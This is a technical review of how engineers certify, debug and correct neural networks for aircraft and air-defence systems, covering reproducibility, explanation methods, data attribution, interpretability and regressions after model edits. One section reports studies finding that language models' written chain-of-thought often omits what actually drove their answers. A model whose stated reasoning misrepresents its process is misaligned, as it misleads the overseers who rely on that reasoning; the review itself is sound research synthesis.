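Many neural networks have an advantage over conventional programs here. An ordinary image classifier does the same number of multiplications for every image, whereas conventional programs often take different routes through their code. Networks whose output varies in length are less suitable. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recurrent network, which works through data step by step, with a variable number of outputs. The same objection applies to a language model whose responses vary in length.

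The hardware is a bigger problem. Cima and colleagues, who worked for EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, estimate that a network that spots objects in six large camera images a second needs about ten trillion operations a second. They found that ordinary processors with the necessary certification evidence were too slow. GPUs are fast enough, but thousands of processing units share memory on each chip and complex scheduling software decides which job runs when, so one job may have to wait for another.

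Manufacturers keep many of these details secret. On NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, proprietary software translates a program into the instructions that the chip executes. An engineer can time a network on a million images and still not rule out a slower run, because the test may have missed the worst combination of jobs. Chips have become faster since the study was done in 2020 and 2021, but speed alone does not solve this problem.

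Engineers can instead use chips whose logic they configure or design themselves. This gives them more control over memory and scheduling, but they then have to verify that logic. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that translates a network into instructions for one such chip. The compiler lays out the operations in advance to make execution time more predictable, and saves the result of each translation step so that an engineer can check it. The paper demonstrates the compiler in simulation on LeNet-5, a very small image network by current standards.

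The design also avoids the rounding problem because it multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds the results in 32 bits. Whole-number addition gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in 32 bits.

Methods for making a language model's output repeatable can make its timing worse. Gond and colleagues' system has to regenerate part of the text when it finds a discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues' system reads prompts one at a time, so a short request can get stuck behind a long one.

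### Moving a model onto an aircraft

Engineers usually train a network on powerful commercial computers and then convert it to run on a different computer aboard the aircraft. The two versions may round differently even if their weights are identical. For example, one processor might round after a multiplication and again after an addition, while another rounds only once, after both. Test results from the original network may then not apply to the converted one.

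Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a team from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describe four levels of detail at which engineers can specify the copy. Each includes the ones before it:

- the mathematical formulas
- the number formats, and what happens when a result doesn't fit
- the order of every addition and multiplication
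- the parts of the processor that carry out each operation, and when they round.

If the two versions match at the last level, they give identical outputs. This is difficult to achieve, so Valot and colleagues propose a weaker requirement called semantics preservation. The copy may give slightly different numbers as long as it passes every accuracy test that the original passed.

If the original is never wrong by more than *E*, and the copy never differs from it by more than *D*, then the copy is never wrong by more than *E* + *D*. One of the team's networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55, and the limit was 1.0, so the copy could differ by about 0.44. Other measures of accuracy allowed smaller differences, the strictest only 0.008.

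The team compared several versions with the original on 4,288 test samples:

| Version | Largest difference from the original | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit whole numbers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 12-bit whole numbers | 0.02 | No |

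The version on the embedded processor, a type of chip that could be used in an aircraft, differed from the original by less than one ten-thousandth of the allowed amount. A second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, gave similar results. But the team measured these differences on samples and acknowledges that it does not yet have a proof covering other inputs. Both networks also estimate quantities, whereas in a classifier even a tiny difference can change the label if two scores are nearly tied.

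A faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes. This helps with repairs, because engineers can usually replay a failure from the aircraft on a laboratory computer.

### The same wrong answer every time

A replay requires the exact input, the version of the weights that was in use, and anything the system had stored from earlier inputs. The helicopter-weight network, for instance, uses the last 16 sets of readings, so the final set alone would not reproduce its answer.

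Even a perfect replay tests only one input. A simple model might multiply each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight, add up the results, and label an aircraft hostile if the total is above zero. The recorded image scores 0.02, so the model labels it "hostile" on every run. In the next image, three pixels with weights of 0.5 are each darker by 0.02, a change nobody would notice. The score falls by 3 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.03, to −0.01, so the model labels this image "friendly" on every run.

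This model is perfectly repeatable but not robust. A robust model makes the same decision when the input changes in small, irrelevant ways. Camacho worries about changes in lighting and sensor noise, which are robustness problems, so making the arithmetic repeatable would not help with them.

A model can also be robust without being repeatable. If the image had scored 5, neither the darker pixels nor a rounding difference in the last digit would have changed the label. For safety, it may matter more that scores are rarely close to the decision threshold than that they are identical on every run.

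Guaranteeing behaviour is harder still. A frozen network either has the required property or doesn't, but engineers cannot test every input to find out. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers need a mathematical proof, and even a proof may not hold for the running network if it assumes exact arithmetic and the computer rounds.

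## Can engineers find out why a learned model made an error?

Engineers can often find out what in the input or training data led to an error. Tracing the error to particular weights is much harder. Some popular methods produce explanations that look convincing but barely depend on the model they are meant to explain.

### Where the cause can lie

Suppose again that an air-defence system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile. There are four kinds of cause, and each suggests a different repair:

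| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fault elsewhere in the system | The radar sends speeds in knots, but the model expects metres per second | Correct the conversion and leave the model alone |
| Missing or wrong training data | The training set has few friendly aircraft of this type, or someone mislabelled them | Add or relabel examples, then retrain |
| A learned shortcut | One radar recorded most of the hostile aircraft in the training set, and the model has learned to recognise that radar's background noise | Record friendly aircraft with the same radar, then retrain |
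| An internal mechanism | Weights that respond to a hostile jet's engine also respond to this aircraft's propellers | Change those weights |

A model with no defect can still fail if it receives the wrong input, so it makes sense to check the rest of the system first. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter 1% of these incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

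Shortcuts are easy to miss because the training data can be plentiful and correctly labelled. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine. Doctors presumably use portable machines more often for very ill patients, so the word would help the network guess who was sick. Adding more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have removed the shortcut.

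These causes overlap. A model learns a shortcut from its training data, and some mechanism in its weights implements that shortcut. Engineers can describe the same error in several ways, but to repair it they need a description that identifies something they can change.

### What a useful explanation has to do

An explanation helps engineers fix an error if they can use it to predict which other inputs will fail, and if removing the stated cause removes the failure.

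Suppose the explanation is that the model relies on one radar's background noise. The model should then often label friendly aircraft recorded by that radar as hostile, but not those recorded by other radars. Engineers can also add the noise to a recording that the model labels correctly and see whether the label changes. If both checks support the explanation, they can retrain the model with friendly aircraft recorded by the noisy radar and test it on new recordings.

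A condition can predict a model's errors without causing them. If the noisy radar is at one airfield, "aircraft near this airfield" will predict the failures well. But sending different aircraft there would not prevent the failures, because the radar would still be noisy.

A successful retraining can also mislead engineers, because the failure may have disappeared only because the model started from different random weights. They can check by retraining several times on the old data and several times on the new data, then comparing how often the failure occurs.

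### Maps of the pixels that mattered

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, engineers usually display the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For a model that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, the gradient is 2 for the first input and −1 for the second. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image.

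In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A map that explains a network's decisions should then change completely. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM methods did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed.

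In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. When the model's weights were random, the scores switched between positive and negative more or less at random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training, produces very similar pictures.

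*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original result therefore shows that a plausible map is weak evidence, but not that the method is useless.

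Later work has used the same check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built so that people can see what each patch of an image contributes. The classifier's maps changed a lot when the researchers randomised its weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the tests to networks that also locate the objects in an image.

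A map that passes these tests depends on the model, but it may still not help engineers fix an error. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute". An engineer can see which part of the image the network used, but not how it used it.

Maps are most useful for exposing a shortcut that is visibly separate from the object. Rudin is generally sceptical of them, but thinks that even an explanation method would have revealed the problem with the word "portable". Background noise that covers the whole radar image would be much harder to spot. *Explainable AI* argues that certifiers should use explanations, but warns that maps can create a false sense of understanding and calls for tests of whether they correspond to real causes.

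### Changing the input and running the model again

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt. Engineers can find such changes by experiment, without access to the model's weights. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference in the output must come from the change they made.

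To find the cause of an error, it is usually better to change something meaningful in hundreds of recordings, such as the weather, the background or the radar's noise, than to look for the smallest change that flips the label. If slightly darkening a few pixels flips the label, the model is not robust, but engineers still don't know what to correct. If removing the noise corrects most of the errors and adding it to other recordings creates new ones, they have good evidence that the noise is a cause.

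The changed input also has to be realistic. If an engineer cuts an aircraft out of one image and pastes it into another, the network may react to the outline left by the cut.

Rudin does not think counterfactuals are sufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but less so for engineers, who can try many changes and look for a pattern. However, changing the input does not show what in the training data caused the pattern, which engineers need to know to correct the data.

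### Tracing an error to training examples

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused an error is to remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million retrainings. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Suppose a simple model has one adjustable number, and training sets it to the average of the examples 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Without the 10, it would be 2. An influence function calculates how fast the number would change if the 10 counted slightly less, then extends that change in a straight line until the 10 no longer counts. This gives an estimate of 2.5, which is a change in the right direction but not far enough.

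For a neural network, the calculation is

influence = ∇*L*(failure)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(example)

Here ∇*L* lists how quickly the model's error changes as each weight changes, first for the failed case and then for the training example. *H* describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. A large positive result means training on the example reduced the error on the failed case, and a large negative result means training on it increased that error.

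The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. *H* is also far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers use approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these on small language models.

Researchers trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any sentences they could find that had a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first had probably learned to handle these from the removed text. They then checked whether influence functions would pick out that text. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself",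 only 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the others mentioned only one. These sentences may not all be mistakes, because a model can learn from indirect evidence, but an engineer could not tell from them what to correct.

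The retrained models also show how hard it can be to remove a cause. The Wikipedia model got right roughly 660 of the facts that its training text reasonably supported. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and some that mentioned only one, the new model still got roughly 400 of them right. The search may have missed some sentences, and some of the new model's correct answers may have been guesses. Even so, deleting the obvious training examples does not guarantee that the behaviour will go away.

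Redundant data makes tracing harder still. If two nearly identical recordings both have the wrong label, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, so both look harmless. Engineers would have to remove them together to see their effect, but there are too many possible groups to test. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that practical methods therefore add up the scores of individual examples, which ignores how the examples interact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting text makes tracing less accurate.

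Influence functions are more useful for cleaning up a dataset than for explaining a single output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to find mislabelled handwritten digits. A digit with the wrong label tends to have an unusually large influence on the model's error for that same digit, since few other examples support the label.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant results for physical machines, using robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers ran a trained robot many times and recorded whether it succeeded or failed. They then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to those outcomes and retrained the robot without the harmful ones. In a simulated benchmark, robots could reach state-of-the-art performance with less than 33% of the data. In experiments with real robots, the method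 also identified demonstrations that taught a shortcut.

All the demonstrations showed someone completing the task, so nobody could have found the harmful demonstrations just by looking for failures. Agia and colleagues also removed the suspected cause and ran the robot again, which few studies of explanation do. But they measured average success, so an engineer investigating one dangerous failure would still have to check that the failure no longer happened.

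### Looking for the mechanism in the weights

Some researchers try to find the parts of a network that produce a particular output. One method, causal tracing, works like this for a language model:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
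3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the values that a few of the network's layers produced in the first run. If the probability rises again, those layers carry information about where the Space Needle is.

Knowing which layers of a language model carry a fact may not help an engineer choose which layers to edit to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They traced each fact, then used an editing method called ROME to replace it with a false one, trying different layers in turn. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between how strongly the layer carried a fact and how well the edit worked was −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

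The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked so well in almost every layer that there was little failure left to predict. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in those tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

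Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. An engineer may therefore be able to change the model's answer without finding where the old answer came from, which weakens the claim that nobody can correct an error without knowing its cause. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the results may not apply to a network that classifies radar tracks.

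Later studies have found cases where location matters more. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some abilities depend on a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. Switching off those heads selectively removed the ability.

In *LACUNA* (2026), researchers stored personal information, such as email addresses, in weights they had chosen. None of the existing removal methods they tested mainly changed those weights. A method given the right location scored 0.915 out of 1 for precision and made the information harder for attackers to recover. Location may therefore matter more for removing information permanently than for changing an answer.

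*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that further training can move the relevant circuits, so an engineer who retrains a model may have to search for them again. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats where information is stored as only one piece of evidence about which weights to update.

Individual neurons are also hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or feature, would correspond to one concept. If one feature represented the radar's noise, an engineer could check whether it was active whenever the system failed, then switch it off and see whether the failures stopped.

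In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these autoencoders find real features. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four autoencoder designs a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

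Almost all the recovered features were common. This is a particular concern for safety, because the feature behind a rare failure may also be rare.

The researchers then ran tests on a real language model, whose true features are unknown. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which an important part stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on how easily people could interpret the features (0.87 against 0.90) and on using them to detect concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore not evidence that the normal autoencoders found real features, although the results do not prove that they found none.

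*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked at more practical tasks, including spotting shortcuts and poor-quality data. The autoencoders initially seemed promising, but simpler methods did about as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which a Google DeepMind team described its own negative results and gave this line of research a lower priority.

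### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps showed how the model actually reached its answer, an engineer could read them and find the faulty one.

Researchers test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning by changing the reasoning or the prompt. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several such experiments. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, or with meaningless filler instead, the reasoning may not have been necessary. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into a step, the model was probably not relying on that step. Researchers have also hinted at a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes affected models' answers, but the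 stated reasoning did not mention them.

The problem also occurs without such tricks. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to opposite questions. For example, it might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning in both ordinary models and "thinking" models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer. The thinking models were generally better, but not entirely reliable.

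*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three thinking models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That study used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) explains that inspecting a model's stated reasoning is unreliable because something that influenced the answer may never appear in the text. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post cited by *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that stated reasoning may be highly informative even when it is not fully faithful. An engineer can use it to decide what to investigate, but needs to check it by experiment.

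### Models that people can read

Rudin thinks engineers should avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A person can follow an interpretable model's whole decision rule, so it doesn't need a separate explanation. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an engineer may not know when. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong, the original and the one that explains it.

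One of her examples is a set of rules that an algorithm learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

A model like this is much easier to repair. If an engineer changes "more than three" to "more than four", the prediction can change only for people with exactly four prior offences, except men aged 18 to 20, whom the first rule already covers. The engineer can work this out without running a test, which nobody can do for a change to the weights of a large neural network.

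Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS is not a learned model, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. But she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted arrests no better than interpretable ones.

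Rudin has evidence from other fields too. In a 2018 competition to predict which borrowers would default, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Interpretable models did just as well, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team improved performance more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting those errors.

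Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Many different models can often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The theory does not guarantee that anyone can find that model. The search can be very demanding, and experts have to decide what "interpretable" means in their field. She argues that in a high-stakes setting, a flawed model is worse than this extra effort. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that black boxes are ever necessary for such decisions.

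Most of this evidence comes from tables of data in which every column has a clear meaning, such as age or debt. In a camera image, no single pixel means "aircraft", so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor easy to understand. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there.

Rudin proposes building networks that compare parts of an image with examples from the training set. To identify a bird, the network finds patches that resemble a typical sparrow's head, throat or feathers, and adds up how similar they are. Unlike a saliency map, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the label. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on.

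In an air-defence system, an engineer might see that the network had matched a friendly aircraft's tail to a hostile one's, and could then replace that example or add others. But ordinary neural-network layers still determine which patches count as similar, and they might have matched the two tails because the same noisy radar recorded both.

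## What else changes when a learned model is corrected?

Correcting one error in a learned model usually changes other decisions too, because every decision depends on the same weights. The new version can be more accurate overall and still fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. Engineers can prevent many of these new errors and find others before release, but not all of them.

### Why a correction spreads

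Suppose a simple air-defence model uses two inputs, an aircraft's speed and how directly it is heading for the base, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight of 1, adds the results and subtracts 1. If the score is above zero, it labels the aircraft hostile.

A fast friendly aircraft with inputs of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.2, so the model wrongly labels it hostile. A training algorithm corrects this by reducing each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. One step might reduce the weights to 0.775 and 0.925, which brings the friendly aircraft's score below zero. But the scores of other aircraft change as well:

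| Aircraft | Speed | Heading | Score before | Score after | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.025 | Friendly (corrected) |
| Hostile A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.01 | Friendly (new error) |
| Hostile B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.065 | Hostile (still right) |

A's score falls further than B's because A is more like the friendly aircraft. Multiplying each of A's inputs by the friendly aircraft's matching input and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.84. The same sum for B is 0.54. In this example, each score falls by a quarter of its sum.

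Something similar happens in a deep network, but the overlap depends on what the inner layers respond to. Two aircraft that look different to a person may overlap strongly inside the network, so engineers cannot list in advance which decisions a change in weights will affect.

### Three ways to change a model

When engineers add data and retrain a model from scratch, they control what it learns from, but not which of many equally good sets of weights the training produces. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Reusing the same random seed would not keep the new model close to the old one, because the added data alters the course of training.

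Fine-tuning continues training the old model, often on a small set of new examples. Nothing makes the model keep its old answers on cases that the new examples leave out. Yan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the old weights still made new errors.

Engineers can also edit selected weights directly. This controls which weights change and by how much, but not which other inputs depend on them.

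### Counting the new errors

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model is right on 9,400 of 10,000 test cases, or 94%. The new model corrects 300 of the 600 errors but makes 200 new ones, so it is right on 9,500 cases, or 95%. Of its 500 errors, 40% are new. A model that corrected 100 errors and made no new ones would have the same accuracy.

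Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips between successive releases of small language models. They ran the models at temperature zero, so random token sampling did not cause the flips. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but it got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved.

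The multiple-choice result probably overstates the problem. Qwen2.5 was right on only about 42% of those questions, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The flips were also concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. In addition, each release replaced the whole model rather than correcting a single error.

### Why a more accurate model can leave its operator worse off

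An operator who works with a model for long enough learns when to distrust it. In the example above, suppose the operator catches 500 of the old model's 600 errors and misses the other 100. The new model still makes 300 of the old errors, and the operator catches 250 of those. But the operator has no reason to suspect the 200 new errors. If the operator misses them all, the number of uncaught errors rises from 100 to 250, although the new model makes fewer errors overall.

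In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could get the right answer without Marvin, but they earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

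After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These workers did better than before. For other workers, Marvin became just as accurate but made errors on new kinds of objects. They did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

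The game was simple, and workers found out after every round whether they had been right. An air-defence operator may rarely find out, so learning a new model's limits could take much longer. The makers could brief operators on what changed, but Bansal and colleagues note that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a form people can understand.

### Editing a few weights

Direct editing seems to be the most contained way to correct a model. Most research on it concerns facts in language models. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that a language model had answered wrongly. The methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%.

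The earlier tests were too lenient. They supplied the correct answer token by token as the model generated its output, so one wrong token could not lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. In one comparison, letting the output run until the model ended it reduced the success rate of ROME, the method that Hase and colleagues used, from 95.4% to 47.8%.

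A single edit had little effect on unrelated answers, but the damage built up with more edits. After 1,000 successive edits, the six methods had an average success rate of only 9.3%. The best, a form of fine-tuning, had a rate of 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%. On average, only 21.3% of unrelated answers stayed the same. That average includes GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights. GRACE changed none of the unrelated answers but made only about 2% of the corrections.

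Other studies have found similar damage. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that most methods failed almost completely after successive edits to models that write programs, although GRACE did much better. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply after 50 edits to models that also process images.

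*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. The values inside a network vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit that shifts a value by 0.1 is negligible if that value normally varies by about 100, but if it normally varies by about 0.01, the shift is ten times the normal variation, and later layers may respond in ways that training did not prepare them for. In one layer of a Llama model, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest. However, the theory does not show that the weak directions carry anything important.

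Ren and colleagues found that editing weights consistently damaged models' core abilities. A simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged, stores corrections as text and looks up the relevant one when a question arrives worked better in all their tests.

Newer editing methods appear to do much less damage. *BetaEdit* (2026) restricts each edit to changes that should not disturb earlier edits, and reports that models still work after 10,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also found that one family of methods preserved language understanding after 10,000 edits. Both papers used a set of facts called CounterFact. When Yang and colleagues scored older methods more strictly on CounterFact, the average success rate fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. The newer methods' corrections may therefore be less reliable than they look, but the evidence that the rest of the model still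 works is more encouraging.

Such restrictions protect only the cases they cover. In the air-defence example, weights of 0.2 and 2.6 would correct the friendly aircraft's label and leave hostile aircraft A's score at exactly 0.2. But a third hostile aircraft, with inputs of 1 and 0.3, would score −0.02 and be labelled friendly. The original correction would not have changed its label.

Correcting one dangerous error is more like the single-edit tests than the tests with thousands of edits, so the main risk may be that the edit fails when the same situation arises in a slightly different form.

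### Preventing and finding new errors

The usual precaution is for engineers to run both versions of the model on a regression set, a collection of cases with known answers, before release. The set should include past failures, cases similar to the one just corrected (such as other recordings from the same noisy radar), and cases where an error would be especially dangerous.

People have to label these cases and keep them up to date. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the set also becomes a less reliable guide to how the model will handle other cases. A simple count gives all errors equal weight, although one hostile aircraft now misclassified as friendly could matter more than 300 corrected false alarms.

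Engineers can also penalise new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues minimise

*L* + *λD*

where *L* is the ordinary training error and *D* is the error on only those examples that the old model got right. A larger *λ* makes new errors more costly. In their tests on predicting crime, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, they could avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding most of them cost more.

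Yan and colleagues found that the same penalty barely helped deep image networks. Focal distillation worked better. It trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with six times as much weight on images that the old network got right. Bansal and colleagues had found imitation less effective, probably because their old models were poor ones to imitate.

Yan and colleagues' results show how the cost can vary:

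| Update | Method | All errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Same network, retrained | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Larger network, more data | Ordinary training | 23.81% | 3.56% |
| Larger network, more data | Focal distillation | 27.90% | 2.44% |

Both columns give percentages of all test images. When the two networks were the same size, focal distillation prevented most of the new errors with almost no loss of accuracy. With a larger new network, it prevented about one new error per 100 images but increased total errors by about four per 100, because the new network was trained to match a much weaker one.

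Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced new errors further in the first case, to 1.70%. Mistakes that only one network makes tend to cancel out. But this takes about 16 times as much computation, which would be a serious problem on an aircraft.

Another option is to keep the old model for cases that the correction should not affect. If the error involved one type of radar, the new model could handle only recordings from that radar. Engineers then have to maintain and test both models and the rule that chooses between them. This works well only if the rule can identify the affected cases from information available when it chooses, such as which radar made the recording.

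Without such a rule, engineers have to guess which answers have got worse. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as low confidence, and none worked best everywhere. They then sent the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model. In one of three tests, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or only about three programming problems out of 164. In the other two, it made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

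*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which an added component can stop the model from answering but cannot change its answer. The component therefore cannot introduce new wrong answers, though it may block some correct ones. This would suit a system that can hand over to a person, but not one that must respond within a millisecond.

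Finally, makers can release an update in stages. They might first run the new model alongside the old one without letting it control anything, then install it in a few vehicles. This exposes the model to real conditions, including ones nobody thought to put in the regression set. But vehicles still running the old model keep the original fault in the meantime, and a small trial may miss rare situations, such as the stopped school buses that Waymo's driverless cars mishandled after an update.

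### Regressions that still get through

Rare errors are the hardest to find. If a correction causes a new error in one case in 100,000, a random set of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. Deliberately adding difficult cases helps only with difficulties engineers can foresee. A repair with a mathematical proof could cover untested inputs, but only for properties someone has defined.

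Engineers can also compare the two models on unlabelled recordings. This shows where the models disagree, but not which one is right, and a person may have to examine thousands of disagreements to find a few dangerous ones.

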